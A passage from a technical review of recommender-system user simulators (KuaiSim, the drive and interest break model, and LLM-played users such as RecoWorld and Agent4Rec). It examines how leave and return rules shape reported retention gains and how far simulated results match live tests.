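The recommendation policy controls P_F, the probability of moving from this state to the next. P_B is the estimated probability that the next state was reached from this one. At the end of the session, the flow must equal the retention reward R. Training penalizes any imbalance between the two sides, so information about R travels back through the session one step at a time.

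The derivation assumes that the policy's action determines the next state. KuaiSim's users and real users both react partly at random, so the proportionality holds only approximately.

Immediate feedback enters by multiplication. The reward for a whole session is

R × exp(α × (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T₋₁))

where rₜ is the immediate reward at request t and α is normally 1. In the live version, R is 1 divided by the return time. Halving the return time then doubles the session's reward, and so does an extra 0.69 points of immediate reward. That is about what an average slate earned in KuaiSim's whole-session benchmark. If the rewards are on a similar scale here, one more well-received slate is worth as much as bringing the user back in one day instead of two. Return time is therefore a fairly small part of what the method optimizes, and longer sessions are an easy way to raise the rest.

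In KuaiSim, *Modeling User Retention through Generative Flow Networks* reports the following results for GFN4Retention and RLUR.

| Data | RLUR return time (days) | GFN4Retention return time (days) |
|---|---|---|
| KuaiRand | 1.786 | 1.496 |
| MovieLens | 1.723 | 1.479 |

The results also include a "retention" score, the average retention reward, which rises from 0.159 to 0.163 on KuaiRand. The paper gives no figure for next-day return. GFN4Retention's return time looks slightly better than AURO's 1.531, but the two figures come from different versions of the simulator, and neither paper tested the other's method.

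When the researchers removed immediate feedback from the reward, the click rate fell by 45%, but return time rose by only 4.7%. Such a small rise is odd because KuaiSim's formula makes the chance of returning depend on how well users receive the last slate. If each click adds 1 point and clicks fell as much on the last slate as elsewhere, the average return time should have risen from 1.5 days to about 2. Perhaps the policy learned to save good videos for the end, or most users' chance of returning was already at its upper limit. In either case, the simulator barely penalized a policy that made most of the session much worse.

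### How the leave rule multiplies a gain

In most other papers that build on KuaiSim, the simulation ends when the user leaves. In *Future Impact Decomposition in Request-level Recommendations*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2024) gave each video in a slate its own reward and a share of the slate's expected future value. Their method, ItemA2C, raised the total reward per session on KuaiRand from 10.01 with ordinary A2C to 13.45, a gain of 34%.

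Most of that gain came from the leave rule, which keeps simulated users in a session longer when they get better slates. Sessions grew from 11.6 requests with A2C to 14.4 with ItemA2C, and longer sessions collect more reward. Total reward divided by session length rose only 8%, from about 0.87 per request to 0.93.

In 2025, Wang and colleagues tested a more general improvement to reinforcement learning in a similar simulator. Their method estimates the value of a user's state separately from the value of an action, so that randomness in users' reactions does not mix with randomness from the policy's own exploration. It raised HAC's total reward on KuaiRand by 35%, from 12.47 to 16.89, but raised reward per request by only about 6%. Their training objective does not include users leaving or returning, and a temper counter ends simulated sessions. They describe how to make simulated users more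 realistic as an open question.

In both papers, nearly all the average results fit the same line:

session length ≈ 3 + 0.85 × total reward

A user who likes nothing therefore leaves after about three requests, compared with about ten under the rule that best fits KuaiSim's own benchmark. The three-request figure is again reconstructed from averages, but the 2024 results support it directly, since the worst A2C sessions had a total reward of about zero and lasted about three requests.

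The difference between the rules strongly affects the size of a reported gain. Suppose a new method raises the average reward per request from 0.5 to 0.9. Under KuaiSim's reconstructed rule, sessions grow from about 13 requests to 18. Under the stricter rule, they grow from about 5 to 13, so total reward more than quadruples. As far as the papers describe, neither rule was fitted to when real people leave, so nobody knows which gain is more realistic.

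A new leave rule can also change return times without anyone touching the return module, because it determines which slate is the last one.

Comparing methods under one rule is still useful because it shows which performs best under those assumptions. A ranking that held under several plausible rules would be better evidence, but even then the size of the gain would mean little outside the simulator.

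### Patience that depends on getting one response

Si and Wei (2026) replaced the leave rule so that session length would depend on how users react to each slate. Each request lowers the user's patience by p if the user responds positively to at least one video and by a larger amount, q, otherwise. The session ends when patience falls below 1. They tried p = 1 and p = 0.4, both with q = 2. The longest sessions they report, 20 and 48 requests, imply that patience starts at 20.

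They used this simulator to test RLCP, a method that varies how many videos the recommender considers. A critic estimates each video's long-term value, and RLCP keeps the videos within a threshold of the highest estimate. After each request, the simulator reports whether the retained set contains a video whose chance of a positive response is close to the highest available. RLCP loosens the threshold by η(1 − α) after a miss, when the set contains no such video, and tightens it by ηα after a hit. With α = 0.1, one miss loosens the threshold as much as nine hits tighten it, so misses settle at about 10%. On a real service, clicks on the videos shown would not indicate whether a better one had been left out, so RLCP would need another source for this signal.

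Si and Wei compared two versions of RLCP with A2C, DDPG, TD3 and HAC in 19 configurations of data, reward, patience and slate size. In each configuration, one of the two versions showed the largest number of different videos, 1.11 to 5.21 times as many as the best competitor. Sessions were about as long as with the other methods, but reward was often lower. In one MovieLens configuration, the version that showed the most videos had a total reward of 11.85, compared with 14.90 for TD3.

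Session length still depended little on the policy under the new rule. Simulated users click on about 60% to 70% of videos, so almost every slate of four or five gets at least one click, and most sessions run close to the maximum. If they clicked on 17.6% of videos, the rate for random insertions in KuaiRand, nearly half of all four-video slates would get no click (assuming independent clicks), and the average session would last about 14 requests instead of nearly 20. Session length could then differ much more between policies.

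Simulated users are even less realistic in their other reactions. The table compares the range of rates in Si and Wei's KuaiRand results with the real rates that *AURO* reports for random insertions.

| Reaction | Real users | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Click | 17.6% | 59–71% |
| Like | 0.48% | 55–63% |
| Comment | 0.035% | 55–65% |
| Follow | 0.026% | 52–61% |
| Dislike | 0.11% | 50–57% |

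Recommendation alone can't explain why simulated users comment on more than half of the videos they see and dislike about half, though recommended videos should get more positive reactions than random ones. GFN4Retention's simulated users had a like rate of 0.86, higher than their click rate of 0.81. One possible cause is that the S-shaped function usually used to turn scores into probabilities gives a probability near 50% for a score near zero. Whatever the cause, any reward that includes likes or comments will be far too high, and so will any return probability that depends on it.

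With three-video slates and p = 1, A2C showed an average of 3.00 different videos across all the users in a batch at each step, so everyone was getting the same three videos. A2C still had the longest sessions of the six methods, at 19.6 requests.

The ranking also depended on the patience setting. With clicks as the reward and slates of four, A2C tied for the longest sessions when p was 1 and had the shortest when p was 0.4. The differences were small and Si and Wei give no margins of error, so both this change and the original ranking may be due to chance.

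### From simulated gains to live ones

In its live test against RLUR, AURO raised the average return rate over seven days by 0.0138%, with an uncertainty of 0.0089%. The gain is statistically significant if that uncertainty is a 95% interval, but falls just short if it is a standard error. Time in the app rose by 0.026%, comments by 0.8% and clicks by 0.3%, while dislikes fell by 1.9%. ESCP, a more general method for adapting to changing conditions, raised the return rate by 0.0123%, practically the same as AURO, although AURO had beaten it by 0.17 days in the simulator.

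GFN4Retention was tested at two stages of a live ranking system. It raised next-day retention by 0.015% at the first stage, where the baseline used fixed weights. At the second, where the baseline already used reinforcement learning, the gain was 0.002% and not statistically significant. Retention gains were larger among less active users, at 0.069% and 0.056% for the two stages. Watch time rose by 0.558% and 0.224%, far more than retention, as expected from a reward that gives so much weight to immediate feedback.

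The most direct comparison of simulated and live results comes from Wang and colleagues (2024), who tested three versions of their approach in both settings. Moving from A2C to ItemA2C raised simulated reward by 34%, but live watch time by only 0.129% and likes by 1.1%. Giving better-received videos a larger share of the future value raised simulated reward by another 15% and live likes by 0.45%, with no significant change in watch time. Simulated reward put the three versions in the same order as live likes but greatly exaggerated the differences. The researchers did not run a live test of the version with the highest simulated reward.

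They also found that ItemA2C methods raised users' chance of returning within the next week by 0.016%. Their simulator could not have predicted this, because it replaces each departing user with a new one.

Other recent Kuaishou systems have achieved live gains of a similar size. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* presents RLIV-UA, which focuses on the relationship between viewers and particular creators. *SWIM* (2026) describes a model that chooses among about 70 candidate lists of videos for each request.

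| Method | Retention measure | Retention | Watch time or time in app |
|---|---|---|---|
| AURO | Return rate over 7 days | +0.014% | +0.026% |
| GFN4Retention, first stage | Next day | +0.015% | +0.558% |
| GFN4Retention, second stage | Next day | +0.002% | +0.224% |
| ItemA2C | Next week | +0.016% | +0.129% |
| RLIV-UA | Weekly | +0.021% | +0.131% |
| SWIM | 7 days | +0.048% | +0.351% |

The table can't be used to rank the methods because their baselines and measures differ, but it does show the size of the live effects. In the simulator, AURO's next-day return was 7.7% higher than RLUR's, a gain several hundred times larger than AURO's live gain on a similar measure.

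Part of this gap arises because a simulated policy has full control of the slate, while AURO's live version is one step in a long pipeline, and later steps rank and filter its choices again. That part would remain even if the simulated users were perfectly realistic. Mismatches between offline and live results also occur without simulators. *KLAN* (2025), which presents a system for choosing the page on which Kuaishou opens, attributes substantial discrepancies to a family of methods that learn from an older policy's data.

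None of the papers here that use KuaiSim reports comparing simulated return times with those of real people whose data was not used to build the simulator. The AURO paper says its version was fitted by maximizing its likelihood on training data, which may include return times, but does not report how well it predicts new ones. Zhou and colleagues replaced KuaiSim with a separate simulator, built from Kuaishou's search logs, that predicts next-day returns. They used the same dataset for their other offline tests, so the simulator and those tests share any biases in the logs.

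Live tests compare policies, so they cannot show whether the simulator gives the right return time for any one of them. They do provide evidence that methods developed in KuaiSim can produce small gains with real users. For AURO and GFN4Retention, the simulator correctly predicted that retention would rise, but it gave almost no indication of how much.

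## A user model in which overuse drives people away

*Learning to Take a Break* (Saig and Rosenfeld, 2022) models users who lose interest when they consume too much, even if they like what they see. The recommender chooses items in its usual way but can answer some requests with a suggestion to take a break. Saig and Rosenfeld look for the share of requests to answer with a break that leads to the most use in the long run. In RecSim's and KuaiSim's ready-made environments, heavy use does not in itself put anyone off a service. The closest is the chocolate and kale environment, where the harm depends on the kind of content, not the amount.

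### Drive and interest

The model gives each user two hidden quantities. Drive, λ, is the rate at which the user currently makes requests. Interest, q, lies between 0 and 1. They change over time as follows:

dλ/dt = −αλ + βλq

dq/dt = γq(1 − q) − δλq

α is the rate at which drive fades by itself, and β is how strongly interest increases it. Interest recovers at a rate set by γ, and consumption reduces it at a rate set by δ.

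These are Lotka-Volterra equations, which ecologists use to model predators and prey. Drive behaves like a population of foxes, and interest like the rabbits they eat. When rabbits are plentiful, the foxes multiply. They eat the rabbits until food runs short, then starve, and the rabbits recover.

In their experiments, Saig and Rosenfeld set α to 0.065, γ to 0.02 and δ to 0.001, and they make β the square of the user's rating of an item, divided by 100. Suppose a new user rates everything 4 out of 5, so β is 0.16, and starts with full interest and five requests a day. (The model has no fixed unit of time, so the day is only an illustration.) Solving the equations numerically gives this course:

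| Day | Requests per day | Interest |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 26 | 0.79 |
| 41 (peak of use) | 48 | 0.41 |
| 83 (lowest interest) | 17 | 0.19 |
| 171 (lowest use) | 2.4 | 0.41 |
| 291 (second peak) | 22 | 0.41 |
| Long run | 11.9 | 0.41 |

Drive grows while interest is above α/β (0.41 for this user) and shrinks when interest is below it. Use therefore peaks after more than half the interest has gone, so a service that waited for use to drop before reacting would be weeks late.

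The model has no sessions, so a user who is driven away simply makes requests less often. At the peak this user makes one every half hour, and at the lowest point one every ten hours. Each swing is smaller than the last, and the user settles at about 12 requests a day. Burnout is therefore always temporary. Users leave for good only if β is smaller than α, meaning the content is too poor to sustain drive even at full interest. With these settings, that happens to someone who rates everything 2, however little they have used the service.

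### What breaks do in the model

Suppose the recommender answers each request with a break with probability p. Only the remaining requests feed drive and use up interest, so both the βλq and the δλq terms shrink by a factor of 1 − p. The rate of requests then settles at

λ* = (γ/δ) × 1/(1 − p) × (1 − (α/β)/(1 − p))

as long as p is at most 1 − α/β. Above that, use dies out. The rate is highest at

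p* = 1 − 2α/β

if β is more than twice α, and otherwise at p = 0. Neither γ nor δ appears in p*, so a user who tires ten times more slowly should get the same share of breaks.

The next table applies these formulas to users who give every item the same rating.

| Rating | Best share of breaks | Requests per day, without → with breaks | Items shown per day, without → with breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
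| 3 | 0% | 5.6 → 5.6 | 5.6 → 5.6 |
| 4 | 19% | 11.9 → 12.3 | 11.9 → 10 |
| 5 | 48% | 14.8 → 19.2 | 14.8 → 10 |

The users who like the content most get the most breaks. The best policy for them keeps their interest at one half, where it recovers fastest.

The last column changes what the gain means. Saig and Rosenfeld measure engagement by the number of requests, including those that the system answers with a break. The number of items shown is (1 − p)λ*, or

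(γ/δ) × (1 − (α/β)/(1 − p))

and this falls whenever p rises. The user who rates everything 5 asks for content 30% more often with breaks but receives a third less of it, because the system turns down nearly half of the requests. If engagement meant items watched, the best long-run policy in this model would never suggest a break. A service that earns money from advertisements between videos would probably want to count it that way.

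### Learning a schedule for each user

A service can't observe α or β, and if its recommender never suggests breaks, its logs don't show how people would respond to breaks. Saig and Rosenfeld therefore combine ordinary logs with small experiments in which each group of users gets breaks at a different fixed rate.

For each group, they train a model that predicts a user's long-run request rate from that user's early history. Applying all of these models to a new user gives several points on that user's curve of requests against p. If z stands for 1/(1 − p), the formula for λ* becomes

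λ* = Az − Bz²

where A is γ/δ and B is A × α/β. Fitting A and B to the points gives α/β as B/A, and from that the best share of breaks.

For the user who rates everything 4, perfect predictions would be 11.88 requests a day without breaks and 12.19 with breaks at 10% of requests. These give A = 20 and B = 8.125, so B/A is 0.406 and p* is 19%. If the second prediction were 1% too high, the method would set breaks at 25% instead. This mistake would have little effect, since the curve is flat near its top and the user would still make 12.2 requests a day.

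Saig and Rosenfeld prove that two break rates are enough to find the best policy if the model is correct and the predictions are exact. For the realistic case they prove a bound. The expected loss in engagement, compared with the best fixed break probability for each user, is at most

η/|p₁ − p₀| × (modeling error + prediction error + random deviation)

where p₀ and p₁ are the two break rates tried and η is a constant. Modeling error is how far real behavior departs from the equations, and random deviation is how far a user's activity over a limited period strays from its average.

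Testing two very different break rates tightens the bound but exposes participants to more breaks. The constant grows with the cube of the largest β/α among users, so a few people who are very easily drawn in can weaken the guarantee. The proof also assumes that everyone stays engaged at both break rates, which leaves out the people a service's operators might most fear losing.

### What the experiments found

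The first experiments used real film ratings from 6,040 people in the MovieLens 1M dataset, but simulated users' behavior with a step-by-step version of the drive and interest equations, in which β changes with each film. Saig and Rosenfeld learned the schedules from small groups with breaks at 5%, 10% and 15% of requests, then tested them on 1,000 other users.

The learned schedules produced 6.48% more requests than a policy without breaks. They also did 5.68% better than a safety switch that temporarily stops serving content when recent use passes a threshold, even with the better of two thresholds chosen in hindsight. The lower threshold did harm. Giving each user the tested break rate with the highest predicted engagement came within about 2% of the full method, so most of the gain came from predicting how individuals respond. An oracle that knew each user's hidden parameters did only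 0.9% better than the learned schedules.

*Learning to Suggest Breaks*, the version published in 2023, adds a test on comic book ratings by 41,932 Goodreads users. In that test, the full method beat the best tested break rate by 5.14% and came within 0.55% of the oracle.

These results show that the method can find good schedules when users behave roughly as the equations assume. They are weaker evidence that breaks prevent burnout, because each simulated user starts within 10% of the long-run levels of drive and interest. None of them starts like the new user above, whose requests rise to 48 a day and then collapse. The gains are also measured in requests, so they don't show whether people watched more films.

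### Who gets a break

Saig and Rosenfeld argue that lasting engagement requires lasting well-being, so a service that plans far enough ahead will look after its users. In their model, breaks do leave people with more interest. But the policy suggests breaks only when they increase later use, and some people might benefit from a break that doesn't increase it.

In one of the paper's tests, the simulated users never tired. Their next request depended only on how good the last items were, with no drive or interest to run down. The method correctly learned that breaks would only reduce use, and gave these users none. Someone who scrolls for hours every night, regrets it and still returns the next evening could produce similar data and so also get no breaks, although they may need them most.

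The equations can represent a user whose use stays high for a while after their interest falls. On day 83 the new user's interest is at its lowest, but they still make 17 requests a day, more than their long-run average. A small α makes this last longer. With α at 0.01 and no breaks, the same user would settle at about 19 requests a day with an interest of only 0.06, much like someone who keeps scrolling without enjoying it.

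However, the model implies a strange policy for this user, which is to answer 87.5% of requests with a break. The simulated user would respond by making 80 requests a day, 70 of them in vain. Real people would presumably give up or open another app.

The model cannot represent a lasting habit. If interest stays at zero, drive always fades, halving about every 11 days at the value of α used in the experiments. Because α and β do not change with experience, even years of daily use affect later behavior only through the current levels of drive and interest. *Balancing Benefits and Risks* (2025) models compulsive use differently, by adding a recommender to a model of addiction in which planning competes with a simpler system that learns from past rewards.

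Interest in the break model is also a poor measure of what people want on reflection, because it increases their use of the service whether or not they would endorse that use. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) separates the two by giving each person an impulsive self and a reflective self. After each item there is some chance that the reflective self gains nothing from watching more, but the impulsive self may keep going. If that chance is 10%, the reflective self wants ten items on average. If the impulsive self then has an 80% chance of controlling each decision, and continues whenever it does, the person watches four more on average. A log would show an average of 14 items, but not that the last four were worthless to the viewer.

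Regulators may judge breaks by a different standard than the model does. *Can't Stop* (2026), a study of ways to interrupt infinite scrolling, quotes European Union guidelines that count such a measure as effective if it deters minors from spending more time on a platform. Breaks might pass this test in the drive and interest model, because users see fewer items even though they ask for more. But the study found that people with low self-control and high impulsivity benefited only from an explicit pop-up, not from two gentler, gradual designs. The researchers therefore consider total time too narrow a criterion, because a design can reduce average use without helping the people most at risk.

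### Fatigue in later models

Later work has mostly modeled fatigue over shorter periods, often as users tiring of a particular kind of content. In *Modeling User Fatigue for Sequential Recommendation* (2024), fatigue depends on how similar an item is to what the user has recently consumed. The natural remedy for this kind of fatigue is more variety, which doesn't require the user to stop.

Xu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory*, also find that variety helps, at least in simulation. They borrow from economics the idea that past consumption of an addictive good makes the next unit more attractive. Their formula for how much a user likes a video is

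aC − ½bC² + wCT

where C is the logarithm of the time spent on the video and T is a fading total of earlier watching in the same session. A positive w means that earlier watching makes the current video more appealing, and they treat this as the sign of addiction. They found a positive average w in two sets of data from short-video apps, with appeal peaking after 6.7 minutes of watching in one and 4.9 minutes in the other.

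The formula supports the fatigue account less well than these figures suggest. Only the term with b lowers appeal, and it depends on the current video alone. When w is positive, more past watching can only raise appeal, so the formula leaves out the accumulated fatigue that Xu and colleagues describe. They also make the total, T, fade by 90% at each step, so it reflects little more than one earlier video. A positive w may simply mean that people who enjoyed one video are in the mood for another.

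They then trained a language model, AddictSim, to predict watch times and used it to test recommendations from a wider range of categories. The simulated peak fell from 6.7 minutes to about 2.3, and w became negative. They present this as a way to protect teenagers but add that services could use the same model to keep adults watching just short of burnout. Neither use shows whether people would quit, because the stock of past watching resets after an hour's gap.

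Other recent simulators model fatigue in users played by language models. In *Exploring Recommender System Evaluation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), the user starts each session with a store of energy that every action reduces, and leaves when it reaches zero. Actions use less energy when the user is interested in the page, much as good items use up less of the user's time budget in RecSim.

In *PsyBer-Agent*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) model something closer to drive and interest. Their simulated user has a "cognitive reserve" between 0 and 1, which changes after each item by 0.35 times the difference between the item's attractiveness and the fatigue it causes. Fatigue is greater when the item is demanding or resembles what the user has already seen. For example, an item with an attractiveness of 0.4 and a fatigue of 0.7 lowers a reserve of 0.6 to about 0.5. They caution that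 the reserve is defined by the model and that they have not checked it against independent measurements of how tired people feel.

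## Simulated users built on language models that decide when to leave

In RecSim and KuaiSim, a session ends when a numeric budget runs out. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, can instead take a description of a user and a slate, then generate text stating whether the user stays and why. *Autonomous Information Seeking* (Lin, Deldjoo and colleagues, 2026) surveys papers that combine recommenders with language-model agents. By its figures, about four of the papers from 2024 used the agents as simulated users, compared with about 23 from 2025. The survey lists the calibration of these simulated users as an unresolved problem.

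### How a language model plays a user

The simulator first needs a profile of the user. In *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026), a language model writes this profile from a person's past choices, as a first-person account of their interests, tendencies and reasons for buying. At each request, the simulator combines the profile, recent choices and the slate in one prompt. The model cannot see the app, so *AlignUSER* (2026) presents each page as text, with a title and short description for every item and more detail if the user clicks.

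The language model's reply has to follow a fixed format so that a program can read it. In *Mirroring Users* (2025), the model first writes what caught the user's attention, what the user knows about it and how the user judges it, then names one item in square brackets.

A simulated user can leave only if the designer includes leaving among the permitted replies or asks the model about it separately. *UserSimCRS v2* (2025), a toolkit for simulating conversations with a recommender, includes a simulator that uses a separate "stopping prompt" to decide whether the user continues.

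These simulated users can be built without data on when people leave. The language model has learned from text how people write about being bored or tired, and the designer relies on it to turn that into a realistic decision about leaving. The resulting decisions may not be realistic. *Decision-aware User Simulation Agent for Evaluating Conversational Recommender Systems* (2026) notes that such users often behave too rationally and don't hesitate when they have too many options.

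### RecoWorld's second chance

*RecoWorld* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) makes the decision to leave central. A team mostly from Meta first released the design in September 2025. It is meant for training recommenders that can follow instructions in ordinary language.

The simulated user goes through a slate one item at a time. For each item, the language model writes its reasoning, chooses an action and updates a "mindset" that carries over to the next item. The simulated user can click, comment, share, like, watch for a stated number of seconds, skip or leave the session.

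When the user chooses to leave, the simulator first prompts them to reflect, give reasons for dissatisfaction and write an instruction, such as a request for more interesting content. The recommender responds with a new slate, and the user continues the session. The session ends only when the user leaves without giving an instruction. In KuaiSim, by contrast, the recommender cannot respond once the user's temper runs out.

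The recommender earns a reward after each slate. Liu and colleagues want this reward to reflect long-term retention, which they define as longer sessions and shorter gaps between them. They suggest measuring it with total session time, clicks or a model's critique of its own performance. They would also simulate several sessions per user, have another language model judge each session against written criteria, and train only on the successful ones.

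However, the design generates only the first half of that reward. The simulated user can remember earlier sessions, but RecoWorld gives no rule for when the user comes back, so training for "retention" means training for longer sessions. Anyone building RecoWorld would have to add a return rule, perhaps by borrowing KuaiSim's geometric distribution or by prompting the language model for a return time.

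### What exists so far

Liu and colleagues call RecoWorld a blueprint and say they present no experimental results. They do not report training a recommender in it or comparing its simulated users with people.

The paper does show one short simulation, in which GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, plays a 30-year-old man who likes deep-sea fishing and mixed martial arts. He watches a lobster-fishing video for 20 seconds, then watches a fight for 30 seconds and likes it. He skips a hairstyling video, watches a second fight for only 15 seconds because he wants variety, and skips another hairstyling video. These reactions are plausible, but he never tries to leave, so the example doesn't show the most distinctive part of the design, in which the user complains and the recommender tries again.

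Liu and colleagues plan two kinds of validation, one of which compares simulated sessions with human ones. Human annotators would start with the same slate as the simulated user and could request changes or stop at any time. This would test departure fairly directly, although people may stop an annotation task for different reasons than they stop watching videos at home.

The other test uses existing datasets. The simulated user chooses where to stop and gives an instruction, and the recommender reorders the remaining items. The test measures whether the new order better matches the real person's choices. A good result would show that the instruction was useful, but not that the real person would have stopped there. Neither test covers return times.

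### Two simulators with test results

*LLM-Powered User Simulator for Recommender System* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) combines reasons generated by a language model with a statistical model. PsyBer-Agent, by Zhang, Shen and colleagues, adds psychological states to the simulated user. Both simulators have been compared with real behaviour, but neither simulates users leaving.

| System | Leaving | Returning | Comparison with real behaviour |
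|---|---|---|---|
| RecoWorld | A stated decision | Part of the reward, but no rule generates it | Planned |
| Kuaishou and City University | None | None | Recorded likes and dislikes |
| PsyBer-Agent | None | None | Click rates of 500 people, and recorded choices |

In the Kuaishou and City University simulator, the language model runs before the simulation starts. It reads each item's description and customers' reviews and lists reasons to like or dislike the item, with keywords and supporting evidence. Three models then vote on whether a particular user would like the item, and the majority decides. The first counts keywords that the item shares with items the user liked or disliked before. The second compares the meanings of the keywords. The third, SASRec, predicts the reaction from the user's history without using the reasons.

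In an example using Yelp restaurant data, the user had disliked a loud, crowded restaurant. When the recommender suggested another loud one, both keyword models voted against it and outvoted SASRec. The next suggestion was a bakery that shared no keywords with the user's history, so the first model chose at random. The other two disagreed with each other, so the first model's random vote decided that the user liked the bakery.

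The simulator's AUC for telling liked items from disliked ones was 0.674, compared with 0.658 for KuaiSim and 0.643 for SUBER, in which a language model judges the items directly. The language model alone scored lowest, which is a reason for caution about RecoWorld's approach. Zhang, Liu and colleagues do not report how well SASRec does by itself, so it is unclear how much the stated reasons help. They name retention as future work.

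Besides the cognitive reserve, PsyBer-Agent's simulated user has two other states, emotional satisfaction and self-congruence. Each moves 35% of the way towards a target after every item. The target for emotional satisfaction is higher when the item suits the user, is new to them and is popular with others. The target for self-congruence is lower when the item resembles the user's recent choices more than their long-term ones. This is meant to capture a conflict between the user's real and ideal selves. But the ideal self is also an average of past choices, so the simulator is comparing recent behaviour with older behaviour.

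In a simulation of 10,000 users, all three states generally fell as browsing went on, but users couldn't leave because their only actions were to click an item or go to the next page. The prompt also forbade going to the next page twice in a row, so a user who disliked two pages in a row had to click an item on the second.

To test PsyBer-Agent, Zhang, Shen and colleagues had 500 people and 500 simulated users each complete ten rounds of browsing. The click rates were 30.0% for people and 29.6% for simulated users. The simulator did much worse at reproducing recorded film choices. It picked the same action as the real person 27.5% of the time, and its click rate was off by 40.6 percentage points. Four other language-model simulators did worse on both measures. The film records may be a poor standard for click rates because they contain only what people chose, but the close match in the first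 test does not hold everywhere. Because everyone completed ten rounds, the first test also provides no evidence about when people leave.

### One trait can decide when the user leaves

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences*, tested two language-model simulators that let users leave, Agent4Rec and SimUSER. Both include an activity trait in the prompt, which should affect how long a user browses but not what the user likes. They changed this trait from low to high while keeping the user's tastes the same. Each user could browse up to five pages of four items, with the best matches first.

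The table shows their results for Agent4Rec with films. A "good" list has ten well-matched items out of 20, and a "poor" list has two.

| List | Activity trait | Pages viewed | Satisfaction score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Low | 1.00 | 3.18 |
| Good | High | 3.10 | 7.44 |
| Poor | Low | 1.00 | 3.06 |
| Poor | High | 3.89 | 6.51 |

Low-activity users left after the first page whether the list was good or poor. High-activity users viewed more pages of the poor list than of the good one, and their satisfaction score for the poor list was twice the score low-activity users gave the good list. Anyone comparing two recommenders with these users could easily measure the mix of activity traits rather than the difference between the recommenders.

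Real users show the opposite tendency. In the film data, more active people gave lower ratings on average (a rank correlation of −0.37), and in data on CD purchases the correlation was negative but weaker. The simulators' high scores therefore seem to come from how the language model interprets the trait rather than from the data.

Kim and colleagues' high-activity users stayed with poorly matched items because of a trait in the prompt. This also casts doubt on Liu and colleagues' suggestion in RecoWorld that if users stay even though the items match their past choices poorly, the recommender has probably helped them explore.

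Kim and colleagues reduced excessive browsing by labelling each page according to how well it matches the user's favourite categories. Two poor pages in a row force the user to leave, and a good page keeps even an inactive user for one more page. This partly replaces the model's judgement with a fixed rule, much like KuaiSim's.

There is limited evidence that the remedy makes simulated users more realistic. Another language model, GPT-4o, rated Agent4Rec's film users 4.15 out of 5 for human-likeness with the remedy and 3.57 without it. Recommenders trained on the corrected users' choices were also slightly better at predicting real people's choices. But Kim and colleagues did not compare when the simulated users left with when real people did.

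### Rewarding the recommender for changing a user's mind

RecoWorld's recommender gets more reward if it persuades a user to stay when they want to leave. Suppose each slate takes five minutes, and after each one the user wants to leave but agrees to try another with probability s. The average session then lasts 5/(1 − s) minutes.

| Chance of trying another slate | Average session |
|---|---|
| 20% | 6.3 minutes |
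| 30% | 7.1 minutes |
| 80% | 25 minutes |
| 90% | 50 minutes |

If real people agree 20% of the time but the language model agrees 80% of the time, simulated sessions are four times as long as real ones. The effect on training is worse, because a trick that raises s by ten percentage points adds less than a minute to a real session but 25 minutes to a simulated one. The recommender would learn mostly to keep users from leaving when they are about to, using whatever works on the language model.

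Nobody has measured s for RecoWorld, and it could be too low or too high. Liu and colleagues write the change in the user's mindset as a function of memory, context, the stated reasoning and any correction the system makes to the user's preference state, but they do not specify the function or fit it to data. The language model therefore determines how easily the user changes their mind.

Liu and colleagues distinguish their recommender, which is meant to follow instructions precisely, from conversational ones that persuade people through authority, emotional appeals or social proof. But a reward based on session time is the same whether the new slate gives users what they asked for or merely makes it harder to stop. The judge that selects sessions for training could reject those where users stayed only because it was harder to stop, if its criteria covered such cases.

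These tactics may fail on real people, but any that work also pose a risk, because a policy trained on millions of simulated departures could keep people watching when they have good reason to stop. Zhang, Shen and colleagues acknowledge that psychology-driven simulators could be misused to optimize manipulative recommendations, and they call for human oversight and staged tests with real users.

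### What stated reasons can reveal

A simulated user who gives reasons can reveal problems that don't show up in a counter. In KuaiSim, the user's temper falls in the same way whether the videos are repetitive, upsetting or dull. As an example of a stated reason, Liu and colleagues describe a user who dislikes a recommendation because they have seen something similar. A developer could count such complaints and find that a policy with long sessions also makes many users complain of repetition.

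Users' reasons for leaving could also improve the reward. If a user leaves because it is late or because they have found what they wanted, the recommender could earn full reward for letting them go. It would try again only when the user complained about the recommendations.

RecoWorld prompts simulated users who leave to give reasons for their dissatisfaction, so a contented user has to invent a complaint or leave without explanation. An open question about why the user is leaving would avoid this.

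The reason a simulated user gives for leaving may still have nothing to do with the decision, since a language model can produce a plausible explanation for almost any choice. Developers could test this by removing the repeated videos and checking whether the simulated users who had complained of repetition now stay. To find out whether real people leave for the same reasons, researchers would have to ask some of them as they leave, and offer others a new slate to see how many stay.

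## What the mechanics reward: satisfaction, habit or neither

The main systems differ in how sessions end, why users return and what earns the policy reward. In the table, RLUR's row describes the live app, which has real users, and the drive and interest model is the one Saig and Rosenfeld use to schedule breaks.

| System | What ends a session | What brings users back | Can users quit for good? | Does past use affect later returns? | What earns reward |
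|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RecSim, time-budget environment | The budget runs out | Nothing | No returns at all | No returns at all | Engagement during the session |
| KuaiSim | Temper runs low | An activity estimate, the last slate's reward and a constant | No, everyone returns within 10 days | Only through the activity estimate, which uses the history | Immediate reward or short return times, depending on the task |
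| RLUR, live | The person closes the app | Anything that brings real people back | Yes, but then there is no return time to learn from | As much as it does in real life | Short return times, watch time and interactions |
| Drive and interest model | No separate sessions | Drive, which interest feeds | Only if the content is too poor | Yes, use builds drive and wears down interest | Requests in the long run |
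| RecoWorld | The user decides to leave | No rule | No rule | No rule | Longer sessions and, in principle, shorter gaps |

For RecSim's time-budget environment, Ie and colleagues assumed that good content leads to continued use and built that link into the time budget. Zhao and colleagues made the same assumption in KuaiSim and built it into the chance of returning. A policy can learn to use these links, but its success isn't evidence that they exist among real users.

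Strictly speaking, these two simulators reward a score rather than satisfaction or habit. The score is item quality in RecSim and mostly clicks and long views in KuaiSim.

The reward is only a score in newer simulators too. In *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026), a language model predicts how users would have reacted to other recommendations, and policies learn from its predictions. In one test, the same model simulates the user for ten turns. The paper acknowledges that this test measures consistency with the simulator, not real long-term satisfaction.

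### What a policy cannot discover

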